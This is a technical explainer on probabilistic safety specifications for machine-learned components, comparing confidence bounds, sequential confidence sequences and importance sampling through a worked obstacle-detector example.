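# Distributionally robust safety specifications and confidence bounds on failure probabilities for learned components

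## What is a probabilistic safety specification, and why do its estimates matter?

A probabilistic safety specification is a requirement that the probability of a system failing in a defined way not exceed a stated limit. Engineers write such requirements for cars, aircraft, robots and software that rely partly on machine learning, for which they usually cannot prove that failure never happens. To check whether a system meets the requirement, they estimate its failure probability from the number of failures in a set of trials. Because the number of trials is limited and test conditions may differ from conditions of use, engineers who treat the estimate as the true probability can approve an unsafe system. Statisticians and control engineers have two main remedies. A confidence bound replaces each estimate with a more cautious number, and a distributionally robust guarantee holds for every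 probability distribution in a chosen set.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues for probabilistic safety specifications over the two usual alternatives. Proving a system safe in every possible scenario works for simple systems, but it becomes too demanding, or too pessimistic to be useful, for a large neural network in real traffic. Simulator testing is much easier, but without a guarantee it can badly underestimate the risk. Some fields already have a target threshold. The paper's examples are 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, and, for self-driving cars, a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per population, which half the respondents in a study it cites would accept.

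### Components, loops and failures

A learned component of a system gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. The usual example is a neural network that takes a camera image and reports whether an obstacle lies ahead. Such a network matters for safety once it is part of a closed loop, which *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes as four repeating steps. A sensor turns the state of the world into an observation, the perception component turns the observation into an estimate of the state, a controller picks an action from the estimate, and the action changes the state. If a car's network misses an obstacle in one cycle, the car is closer to it in the next and has less room to brake.

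In this description, the trained network is a fixed function, and the randomness comes from its environment, such as the light, the weather and the colour of the car in front. A failure probability therefore depends on both the component and the distribution of conditions it operates in, so the same detector can have different miss rates in July and November.

A specification also has to define what counts as a failure. For example, He and colleagues give each scenario the value 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and call the average of these values over the distribution of scenarios the residual risk. This average is the failure probability p, and the specification requires p ≤ q, where q is the threshold. *Lumos* (2025), on the certification of systems that contain language models, gives an example in the same form. It requires the probability of a safe response to be at least 0.99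 over a distribution of prompts that tend to elicit harm, which means that p is at most 0.01.

For a system that moves, a safety specification usually covers a period of time. A typical one is "with probability at least 0.99, never leave the safe set", where the safe set contains the states that the engineers accept as harmless. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a property of this type for an emergency braking system, which must stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle at every time step until the car stops. A run that breaks the limit even once counts as a failure. In the typical specification, the 0.99 applies to the whole run, which is far stricter than requiring 0.99 at each step. A system that stayed safe with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps would complete only about 37% of its runs safely.

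### Checking a system and deriving a requirement

A component can make a mistake without harming anybody. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) call a perception unit faulty when it breaks its own specification, and use "failure" only when the whole loop acts unsafely. If only perception can go wrong, the probability of failure is the probability of a fault times the probability that a fault leads to failure. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception in automated driving, makes the same distinction. Its top-level claim bounds the probability of a crash caused by misperception and excludes misperceptions that do no damage.

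Engineers work in both directions between component estimates and the system's threshold. To check a system, they use the component estimates to determine whether it meets the threshold. Testing the whole system may not help, because its failures may be too rare to appear in any practical number of tests. Testing components separately can also produce stronger results for the same amount of computation, as it did with *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool that combines probabilistic guarantees for separate components.

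Deriving a component's specification means starting from the system's safety threshold and working out how good the component has to be. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) does this for a camera that detects intruding aircraft. Each combination of detection probability and field of view gives some probability of collision, and the method searches for all the combinations that keep it below a threshold. A perception team can then build to those combinations without simulating the whole aircraft each time. For cars, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) links a target of one collision in 10⁶ or 10⁷ hours to a perception error rate, in both directions.

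Checking and deriving both rely on estimates. The uncertain estimate in checking is usually the component's failure rate, while in deriving it is often the relation between component and system, which engineers such as Katz and colleagues have to estimate from simulated runs.

### A running example

Suppose a car has a learned obstacle detector. The detector missed 3 of 1,000 obstacles in a test, so its estimated miss probability p̂ is 0.003. The detector has two chances to detect each obstacle before it is too late to brake, and the car collides only if the detector misses both times. The specification permits a collision in at most 1 encounter in 10,000.

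If the two looks are independent, the probability of missing both times is p². This must be at most 0.0001, so p must be at most 0.01. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the general rule that, when a system fails only when all n independent detectors fail, the permitted failure probability of each detector is the nth root of the system's. If p is 0.003, the probability of missing both times is 0.000009, or 9 collisions in a million encounters against a permitted 100.

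If 0.003 is the detector's true miss rate, the system passes by a factor of about 11 at the system level and 3 at the detector level. But 0.003 is an estimate, so this calculation alone does not show that the system meets the specification.

### Why the estimate cannot stand in for the probability

A detector with a true miss rate of 0.012 narrowly fails the requirement, which permits at most 0.01. In a test on 1,000 obstacles it would miss 12 on average, but the number varies between tests. In about 35% of them it would miss 10 or fewer, and a rule that accepts any detector with p̂ of at most 0.01 would accept it. The same rule would accept a worse detector, with a true rate of 0.015, in about 12% of tests, so an estimate just under the threshold is weak evidence that the true rate is under it.

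The running example has a larger margin than that, but the same problem. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.006, double the measured rate, would have three or fewer misses in about 15% of tests. The second look then enlarges the error, because underestimating p by a factor of two means underestimating the collision probability by a factor of four.

Choosing a component by its test results also tends to make its estimated failure rate too low. This is easy to overlook because the choice is made before anyone writes a specification. Suppose a team trains twenty detectors, each with a true miss rate of 0.015, tests each on a separate set of 1,000 obstacles and keeps the one with the fewest misses. The chance that at least one detector meets the 0.01 limit in its test is about 92%, although none has a true miss rate that low. The selected detector will typically show about 8 misses, an apparent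 rate of 0.008, even though its true rate is the same as the others'. Testing the selected detector again on new data would remove this bias, but would require another 1,000 labelled obstacles.

Katz and colleagues face this problem on a larger scale, since deriving a requirement means judging many candidates at once. In one example, they judge 441 combinations of perception errors for a camera-based controller that balances a pendulum, using a failure threshold of 0.1. The simple method compares the observed failure rate at each combination with the threshold, but it is reliable only with a great many simulations. They ran 10,000 per combination to establish the ground truth. Their other methods need fewer simulations and accept a combination only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 95%. Even so, one of these methods accepted an unsafe combination near the edge of the safe range after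 5,000 simulations in total, which they consider expected under a 95% rule.

Simulator experiments give direct evidence that point estimates can cause errors at system level. Cleaveland and colleagues drove a car towards a stationary obstacle in CARLA, a driving simulator, and collected 181,000 outputs of a modern object detector at known distances. They sorted these into distance bins and used them to build several models of the braking system. They then ran the braking system itself 500 times, with 330 crashes, and compared the models with the results. The model that used the raw detection rate in each bin never contained the true probability of safety, whatever the width of the bins. Replacing the raw rates with confidence intervals corrected this when the bins were narrow, but not when they were wide, because the detector's performance changes with distance inside a bin. Point estimates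 were therefore probably not the only source of error in this experiment.

### Three sources of error

He and colleagues set out where the rest of the trouble comes from. They derive a sufficient condition for a system to meet its threshold, which in plain terms reads:

observed share of failures + sampling error + error in the model of the system + error in the model of the environment < q

The condition applies to scenarios that a formal proof does not cover. It adds the absolute sizes of the errors, so errors that would cancel in reality still add up, and a safe system can fail the condition. The condition also does not give values for the errors. Standard statistical methods can estimate the sampling error, but they need many samples when failures are very rare. He and colleagues describe the other two errors as hard to calculate.

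Sampling error is the difference between p̂ and p that comes from running a finite number of tests. It shrinks as that number grows. Testing the detector on 100,000 obstacles instead of 1,000 would make the estimate of its miss rate about ten times as precise.

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution tested and the distribution in use, and it corresponds to the environment term in the inequality. If all 1,000 obstacles in the test stood in daylight and the car also drives at night, testing another 100,000 daylight obstacles would only improve the estimate of the daylight rate. Peper and colleagues therefore handle the two errors separately. They use confidence intervals to cover the sampling error in the original environment, then collect new data from the environment where the system will operate and calculate the probability that the original model still covers the behaviour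 there.

An error in the system model is a mistake about how the parts produce the outcome. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), for instance, makes the simplifying assumption that only the perception output is random: once the detector reports an obstacle, the car brakes, and the effect of braking is certain. The running example makes that assumption too, and adds a more doubtful one, that the two looks are independent. Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers to be as different as they could make them, with separate data, architectures and starting weights, and still found correlations close to 0.60 between their errors. These were small academic image sets and the networks were classifiers, so the figure itself doesn't carry over to a car. But two looks by one detector at one obstacle have, if anything, more in common than two networks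 trained apart. (Fog that hides an obstacle from both looks could count as an error about the environment or about the system. What matters is that the safety argument accounts for it somewhere.)

### Confidence bounds and ambiguity sets

A confidence bound accounts for sampling error by replacing p̂ with a larger number computed from the same test. The method is chosen so that the true p would fall below this number in a stated share of repeated test campaigns. This share is the confidence level, 1−δ, where δ is the permitted error rate of the bound. The two probabilities in such a specification are easy to confuse. The threshold q limits how often the system may fail, while δ limits how often the method may give a number that is too low. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) makes the same distinction for testing by simulated runs, with one number bounding the rate of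 violations and another bounding the chance that an unrepresentative sample has invalidated that bound. A 95% confidence level doesn't mean that the car is safe in 95% of encounters. The bound also doesn't cover night driving if the test took place by day.

An ambiguity set accounts for uncertainty about the distribution itself. The engineer chooses a set of distributions, often all those within some distance, called the radius, of a reference distribution such as the test data, and requires the specification to hold under every one of them, including the worst. The guarantee applies in use only if the distribution encountered there lies inside the set. A larger radius covers more distributions, but it also leads the engineer to reject more systems that are in fact safe. This excess strictness is called conservatism.

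*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) combines the two remedies in a security monitor for AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as reading and sending files. The monitor relies on learned tools, such as a detector of personal data, that sometimes fail. The method first uses tests to put a confidence bound on each tool's failure rate. It then computes an upper limit on the probability that a whole run breaks the security policy. This limit holds for any correlation between the tools' errors, so the method does not need the independence assumed in the running example. It does assume that an attacker cannot change how often the tools fail, and the paper does not validate that assumption.

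## How far can a measured failure rate be from the true one?

There are several formulas for a confidence bound on a failure probability, and they can give very different limits at the same confidence level. With the running example's 3 misses in 1,000, the detector meets the required 0.01 under some formulas but not under others.

All the limits below are one-sided with a confidence level of 95% (δ = 0.05), unless the text gives another level. One-sided means that the limit guards only against a true failure rate higher than the measured one, because a detector that fails less often than its test suggested is not a safety problem. The formulas assume that the test outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the team fixed the number of tests n before it started. Later parts of this section cover what happens when n is not fixed in advance, and then when the outcomes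 are not independent.

### Hoeffding's inequality and its variance-aware rivals

The simplest bound comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963:

p ≤ p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 tests the second term is 0.039 whatever the results, so the limit for the detector is 0.042. The formula requires only that each outcome lie between 0 and 1 (here 1 is a miss and 0 a detection), so the second term must be large enough for the most scattered outcomes possible, which for pass/fail results occur at a true rate of one half. Misses at a rate near 0.003 scatter far less, but the second term is no smaller for them.

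The bound's width depends only on n and δ, so engineers can work out how many tests they need before running any. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) did this in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* for a neural network that steers a simulated car from camera images. They counted each simulated drive as a pass if the car stayed in the safe set throughout, and took the number of drives from the two-sided version of the bound, n > ln(2/δ)/(2θ²), where θ is the largest error they would accept. Knowing n in advance also lets a team run all the drives in parallel. Small probabilities require many drives. At 95% confidence, an error of 0.01 takes 18,445 drives, and an error of 0.001 takes more than 1.8 million.

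Bennett's inequality does better by using the variance V of the outcomes:

p ≤ p̂ + √( 2V ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / (3n)

For large n the added margin is about 2√V times Hoeffding's. At a miss rate of 0.003 this factor is about 0.11, so the margin would shrink to roughly a ninth. But V is a property of the true distribution, which the engineer doesn't know. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced it with the sample variance Vₙ, which anyone can compute from the test results. Their empirical Bernstein bound is

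p ≤ p̂ + √( 2Vₙ ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

The proof combines Bennett's inequality with a second bound, by which the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by at most √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n−1)). Each bound may fail with probability δ/2, which is why the formula contains 2/δ. Substituting the second bound into the first replaces the true standard deviation with the sample one and adds a term of 2 ln(2/δ)/(n−1), which is six sevenths of the last term in the formula.

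For 3 misses in 1,000, Vₙ is 0.002994. The square-root term is 0.0047 and the last term is 0.0086. Adding these to the measured rate of 0.003 gives a limit of 0.0163, which is much lower than 0.042 but still above 0.01. The last term, which doesn't depend on the test results, makes up more than half of the limit.

### Bounds made for counting failures

The Chernoff bound in its Kullback–Leibler form measures the gap between two failure rates in a different way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between an observed rate a and a true rate b is

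kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−b))

and if the true rate is p, the chance of observing a rate of p̂ or lower (for p̂ below p) is at most e^(−n·kl(p̂, p)). The upper limit is the largest p for which this expression is still at least δ, in other words the largest p with kl(p̂, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. A computer finds it by trial and error in a fraction of a second. The divergence grows quickly as two small rates move apart, which reflects the fact that rates of 0.003 and 0.042 are easy to tell apart with 1,000 tests, while 0.500 and 0.539 are not. For the detector the limit is 0.0094.

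Clopper and Pearson's method, from 1934, skips the inequality and uses the binomial distribution itself, which gives the exact probability of each possible number of failures. With k failures in n tests, the upper limit is the p that solves

P(k or fewer failures in n tests, if the true rate is p) = δ

The solution is the 1−δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k, which any statistics package can compute. For 3 misses in 1,000 it is 0.0077. A detector with that miss rate would miss three or fewer obstacles in 5% of such tests, and any worse detector would do so less often.

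A Bayesian bound starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the engineer believes about p before the test. If the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, the distribution after the test is also Beta, with parameters a+k and b+n−k, and the bound is its 95% quantile. A uniform prior (a = b = 1) gives a bound of 0.0077, slightly below the Clopper–Pearson limit. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), another common neutral choice, gives 0.0070.

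The Bayesian limit has a different meaning from a confidence limit, though. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, points out that a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the prior and the data, and that people often misread confidence intervals this way. The Bayesian limit therefore depends on the prior. A team that adds the equivalent of 1,000 earlier tests without a miss to its uniform prior would get a limit of 0.0039 from the same 3 misses. This is a fair use of evidence if the earlier tests were of the same detector under the same conditions, but if they were of a previous version, half the evidence in the safety case is about a different detector.

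The table compares the limits. Its last column gives the corresponding collision rate for two independent looks. The specification requires this rate to be at most 1.

| Bound | Upper limit on the miss rate | Collisions per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.042 | 17 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.016 | 2.7 |
| Chernoff (Kullback–Leibler form) | 0.0094 | 0.88 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0077 | 0.60 |
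| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.0077 | 0.60 |

The first four are all valid 95% bounds, but the same 1,000 results meet the specification under only two of them.

### Why the exact bound wins, and where it doesn't apply

A team can legitimately report the Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.0077, the lowest of the three, provided it chose the method before the test. The Clopper–Pearson limit can never be above the Chernoff limit, because Chernoff's expression is an upper estimate of the binomial probability that Clopper and Pearson calculate exactly. The Chernoff limit can never be above Hoeffding's, because Hoeffding's formula replaces kl(a, b) with 2(a−b)², which is never larger. The limits differ because the Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds use these looser estimates, and the difference can be large. Hoeffding's bound does not rule out a true miss rate of 0.042, for example, but a detector with that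 rate would miss three or fewer of 1,000 obstacles less than once in 100 trillion tests.

Another reason empirical Bernstein does worse here is that it estimates the variance separately, even though the variance of a pass/fail outcome, p(1−p), is determined by the mean p. Substituting p(1−p) for V in Bennett's inequality and solving for p gives a valid limit of 0.0126, compared with 0.0163 when the variance has to be estimated from the sample. The exact binomial calculation removes the remaining slack.

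Suppose the team instead scores each encounter by the share of the available braking distance that the car used, a number between 0 and 1, and in 1,000 encounters the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to these graded scores, since there are no failures to count. The Chernoff bound holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1, but it allows for every score being 0 or 1, and it gives an upper limit of 0.232 on the true average. Hoeffding gives 0.239. Empirical Bernstein gives 0.213, because it takes into account how tightly the scores cluster. All three need a known range. If a score can be arbitrarily large, a very rare and very bad outcome can dominate the average without appearing in the test.

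Maurer and Pontil's 2009 bound is no longer the best of its kind. In *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) call such a bound sharp if, for large n, its width matches that of the Bernstein bound computed from the true variance. The 2009 bound is not sharp as stated because it uses 2/δ in place of 1/δ, which widens the leading term by about 11% at 95% confidence. Splitting the permitted error more carefully between the two halves of the proof makes it sharp. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas also report that more recent bounds, by Howard and colleagues and by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, are considerably tighter in experiments.

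Another option for graded outcomes is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives a band around the whole distribution of outcomes. The bound is then the worst average that any distribution in the band could have. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, prove that the resulting interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be as little as half as wide. Over 44 benchmark cases with 500,000 runs each, it was narrower by a factor of 1.72 on average. The gain was large partly because the known ranges in those cases were very loose.

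### The normal approximation

Many introductory courses teach a quicker formula. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent outcomes roughly follows a normal distribution, so the limit is

p̂ + 1.645 × √( p̂(1−p̂) / n )

For the detector this gives 0.0058, lower than any limit in the table. It is too low. With about three expected failures, the distribution of the count is lopsided: it can't go below zero and has a long tail upwards. The formula also uses p̂ twice, once for the centre and once for the spread, so a lucky test makes both too small at once. (A test with no misses at all would give an upper limit of exactly zero.)

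A detector with a true miss rate of 0.006 misses three or fewer obstacles in roughly 15% of tests, and in those tests the normal upper limit is always below 0.006. The limit is therefore too low about three times as often as the 5% maximum it is supposed to meet.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found the same problem in simulated evaluations of language models. With few questions, intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true value less often than they should. Bayesian credible intervals and Wilson intervals did not have this problem. The Wilson interval also comes from the normal approximation, but it uses the spread implied by each candidate p instead of the spread implied by p̂. For the detector, it gives a limit of 0.0075.

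Budde and colleagues nevertheless class the Wilson interval as unsound, along with the normal interval and several others. The two papers apply different standards. A method can reach 95% on average over all possible values of p and still fall short at particular values, whereas Budde and colleagues require at least 95% at every value. Theirs seems the better standard for a safety specification, because the detector has one true miss rate and the method needs to work at that rate. The Wilson limit is so close to the exact Clopper–Pearson limit here that the choice would rarely change a decision, but the exact limit takes no more effort to compute, so there is little reason to give up its guarantee.

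The normal approximation can fail much more badly with graded outcomes. Budde and colleagues built a small model in which a rare path accounts for the whole expected value, and computed 95% normal intervals from 500 runs. The intervals contained the true value only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance that a one-in-1,000 event happens at least once in 500 runs. When no run takes the rare path, every outcome is the same and the interval shrinks to a single, wrong value.

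### Stopping at a good moment

All the bounds so far hold when the number of tests is fixed in advance. But test teams often run a batch, look at the result, and run more if it isn't good enough.

Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of exactly 0.01. The team tests it in batches of 1,000 obstacles, computes the Clopper–Pearson limit from all the results so far after each batch, and stops as soon as the limit falls below 0.01. After each of the first three batches, the chance that the limit is too low is less than 4%, within the permitted 5%. But the chance that it is too low after at least one of the three is about 7%. Each further batch adds another chance for the limit to be too low, and the team stops as soon as this happens. The 5% guarantee applies to a fixed number of tests, so it does not cover a number that depends on the results.

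Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, consider two-sided intervals that contain the observed rate and shrink in proportion to 1/√n, as the Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and Clopper–Pearson intervals do. They prove that, for a small enough δ and some true rates, with probability 1 the interval excludes the true rate at some sample size. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its true value. The largest deviations shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√n, so if a team tests for long enough, the interval will at some point be too narrow to contain the true rate.

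### What the software does

This problem matters in statistical model checking, in which a program simulates a model of a system many times and estimates the probability that the system meets a specification. Budde and colleagues collected the default methods of current tools. Of the eight that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five use a sound method, and three of those five use Hoeffding's bound (also called the Okamoto bound in this field). In the sequential setting, where the user sets the precision and the tool determines the number of runs, only two of ten tools use a provably sound method, and both use Hoeffding's bound. Of the other eight, some compute a new interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, and two use a method by Chen that appears sound in practice but lacks a full proof.

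To see whether this matters for realistic models, Budde and colleagues ran the methods 5,000 times on each of 44 benchmark cases with graded outcomes and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true value. With 1,000 runs, the normal interval's coverage was below 95% by a statistically significant amount in 10 cases, and the lowest coverage was 90.8%. Stopping when the interval was narrow enough gave worse coverage, with 16 significant shortfalls and a low of 72.3%. Average coverage over all 44 cases was still close to 95%, at 94.6% for the fixed number of runs and 93.7% with stopping, so a user who checked a tool on a few typical models could easily conclude that it works.

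Hoeffding's bound is sound, but in the sequential tests it hit the ten-minute time limit in 39 of the 44 cases. For estimating probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson, which needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01, while Hoeffding needs 18,445. They have built it into their own tool, MODES, whose earlier version was among the tools with unproven or inefficient defaults.

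Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, surveyed tools that learn the model itself from data and found that these also usually apply Hoeffding's inequality to each estimated transition probability. They found that one of the exceptions, a newer method based on scenario optimisation, is a weaker version of Clopper–Pearson. By using better statistical methods and some of the model's structure, they cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

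### Bounds that hold at every moment

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true failure rate with probability at least 1−δ. A fixed-n bound gives this guarantee only for each sample size separately. Because a confidence sequence covers every sample size at once, the team can check the results as often as it likes and stop for any reason. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) describes such sequences as generalisations of the Hoeffding, Bernstein and Bennett bounds, and most of the familiar bounds now have a confidence-sequence version.

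The simplest way to build confidence intervals that hold at every look is to divide the total allowed error probability, δ, among the looks. If look number i gets an error probability of δ × 6/(π²i²), the total over any number of looks is at most δ. With δ = 5%, the first look gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%. Kueffner and colleagues show that if each look gets half the error probability of the one before, and the looks are evenly spaced, the width of the intervals never shrinks to zero, because the extra confidence required at each look cancels the benefit of the extra data. Spacing the looks further and further apart solves this, but leaves long periods in which the team learns nothing new.

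Dividing δ in this way gives looser bounds than necessary, because it treats the looks as separate experiments when each one contains all the data of the last. A better method uses a series of bets. For each candidate rate q, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that q is wrong. Before each test, the gambler uses the results so far to assign a probability to each possible outcome. After the test, the stake is multiplied by the probability the gambler gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability of that outcome under q. If q is the true rate, these bets are fair and the expected stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the team can therefore discard q as soon as the stake against it reaches 20, and the sets of rates that remain after each test form a 95% confidence sequence.

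If the gambler's predictions start from a uniform prior, the stake after k failures in n tests has a simple formula:

stake against q = B(k+1, n−k+1) / ( qᵏ (1−q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ )

where B is the Beta function. For 3 misses in 1,000, the stake reaches 20 at q = 0.0164. The freedom to stop at any time therefore costs more than a factor of two compared with Clopper–Pearson's 0.0077, and the detector no longer passes. If misses kept coming at the same rate, it would pass after about 2,600 obstacles.

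Good predictions by the gambler can remove some of this extra width. The guarantee holds however the gambler predicts, as long as each prediction uses only earlier results. A prior that expects a miss rate of around 0.005 (a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 200) brings the limit after 1,000 obstacles down to 0.0106. A bad prior only makes the interval wider, whereas in the Bayesian bound it can make the limit wrong.

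Kueffner and colleagues built several of these constructions into a tool for models with many unknown transition probabilities. They ran 20 variants ten times on each of 16 benchmark models and compared the number of samples each variant needed with the number the best variant needed on the same model. The variant they prefer, which tests the final quantity of interest directly instead of estimating each transition probability, averaged 1.3 times as many samples as the best. The betting method with the uniform prior averaged 1.5 times as many. The only earlier method they consider sound averaged 50 times as many, which is the basis for their claim of a fifty-fold saving.

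The fifty-fold saving is correct, but only part of it comes from confidence sequences. The earlier method combines Hoeffding's bound with halved error shares and very widely spaced looks. Kueffner and colleagues also tested the old sample-then-solve procedure with Clopper–Pearson intervals and error shares that fall with the square of the look number, and it averaged 5.9. Most of the saving therefore comes from replacing those settings, while confidence sequences and the sampling strategy they make possible contribute a further factor of about four. The models were also of moderate size, so that others could repeat the experiment quickly.

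Six of the earlier methods reuse the full δ each time they check the data, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. But Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which an implementation based on Hoeffding's bound reliably gave wrong answers, because the bound is loose enough to compensate for the error. A tool that replaced Hoeffding's bound with Clopper–Pearson to reduce the number of samples, and changed nothing else, would lose that protection.

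A team that doesn't need complete freedom has simpler options. It can allocate part of δ to a rough first estimate, use that to calculate how many tests it needs, and then run exactly that number. If it only wants to know whether p is above or below a threshold, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, is usually efficient, provided the team accepts a narrow band around the threshold in which the test may give either answer. If it can fix n in advance, Clopper–Pearson gives the lowest guaranteed limit of the methods compared here.

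### What counts as one test

Every calculation above takes n to be 1,000 because the detector was tested on 1,000 obstacles. This is right only if the outcomes are independent, and in road data they often aren't. Images from the same drive share the same weather, light, camera and street, so if the detector misses one cyclist in heavy fog, it will probably miss the next one too.

Suppose the 1,000 obstacles came from 100 drives with 10 obstacles each, and all three misses happened on one foggy drive. Even if the drives are independent of each other, the obstacles within a drive are not. A safe approach is to treat each drive as a single test, scored by the share of its obstacles that the detector missed. One drive then scores 0.3 and the other 99 score 0. The average is still 0.003, but n is now 100, and the Chernoff bound rises from 0.0094 to 0.040, so the detector fails by a wide margin.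 This bound holds for any correlation within a drive, so it is pessimistic if the obstacles were nearly independent.

A common approximation lies between the two. If n outcomes are divided into groups of m, and any two outcomes in a group have correlation ρ, the data carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m−1)ρ) independent tests. With ten obstacles per drive and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 obstacles carry about as much information as 180 independent tests. The formula is useful for planning, but it gives no guarantee, because ρ has to be estimated, and an estimate based on three misses is very poor.

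Many confidence sequences don't require independence. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, who consider independence unrealistic for many data streams, assume only that the expected value and variance of the next outcome stay the same whatever has happened before. This assumption is weaker than independence for graded outcomes, but it still implies independence for pass/fail outcomes, because the chance of a miss must be the same after every possible history. The fog violates this assumption too, since a miss is more likely after another miss.

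## What if failures are too rare to appear in ordinary tests?

The detector in the running example missed 3 obstacles in 1,000. A better one might miss none, and a measured rate of zero obviously doesn't mean that it never fails. Clopper and Pearson's exact method still gives a limit in this case, and the formula becomes very simple. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1−p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance equals δ:

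p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

For small p, (1−p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so the limit is roughly ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure give a limit of about 0.003.

The same formula gives the number of failure-free tests that each limit requires. The detector's limit of 0.01 requires 299 tests. The whole car's limit of 1 collision in 10,000 encounters requires 29,956, and a limit of one in a million requires 2,995,731. If each flight hour counts as one test, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years to show that it meets the aircraft target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

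A system also has to be much safer than its threshold to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it completes three million tests without a failure only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate has to be about one in 28 million. A team can decide in advance to allow one failure, but then it needs 4.7 million tests.

### Testing where failures are common

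Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by choosing difficult cases on purpose and correcting for the choice afterwards. Let f(x) be the probability of meeting case x in use, and g(x) its probability in the test. The distribution g is called the proposal. The engineer

1. draws n cases from g,
2. runs the system on each and records ℓ = 1 for a failure and ℓ = 0 otherwise,
3. multiplies each result by the likelihood ratio w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and
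4. averages the products.

The estimate is therefore

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ)

A case that is 500 times as common in the test as in use counts for 1/500 of a failure. The expected value of each product is the sum of g(x) × f(x)/g(x) × ℓ(x) over all cases. The g(x) cancels, and what remains is p. The variance of the estimate is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) ( E[w²ℓ] − p² )

where E is the average under g. In an ordinary test every weight is 1, and the formula reduces to p(1−p)/n.

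Suppose a detector misses 10% of obstacles in dense fog and none in other conditions, and that one encounter in 1,000 happens in dense fog. Its miss rate is then 0.0001. An ordinary test of 1,000 obstacles has a 90% chance of producing no misses. If the team places half of the 1,000 obstacles in fog, it can expect about 50 misses. Each miss has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. The variance of one weighted result is 0.05 × 0.002² − 0.0001² = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for one ordinary result. An ordinary test would need about 526,000 obstacles to be as precise.

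Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts, which shows what makes a good proposal:

Var(p̂) = (p²/n) × [ (1−r)/r + D/r ]

Here r is the share of tests that fail under the proposal, and D measures how far the mix of failures in the test differs from the mix in use. In the fog example, r is 0.05, and D is zero because every failure has the same weight. A proposal that produces many failures can still be bad if most of them are of one kind, because the other kinds then have very large weights.

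### A confidence limit for weighted results

Importance sampling estimates the failure probability, but a safety specification needs an upper limit on it. Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply because the weighted results are not pass/fail outcomes. In the fog example, each can be 0, 0.002 or 1.998. Hoeffding's bound would ignore the reduction in variance that importance sampling was used to achieve.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) therefore adapt Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They divide each weighted result by the largest possible weight W so that it lies between 0 and 1, apply the bound, and multiply back by W. The resulting formula is the same as before, except that it uses the sample variance of the weighted results and multiplies the last term by W.

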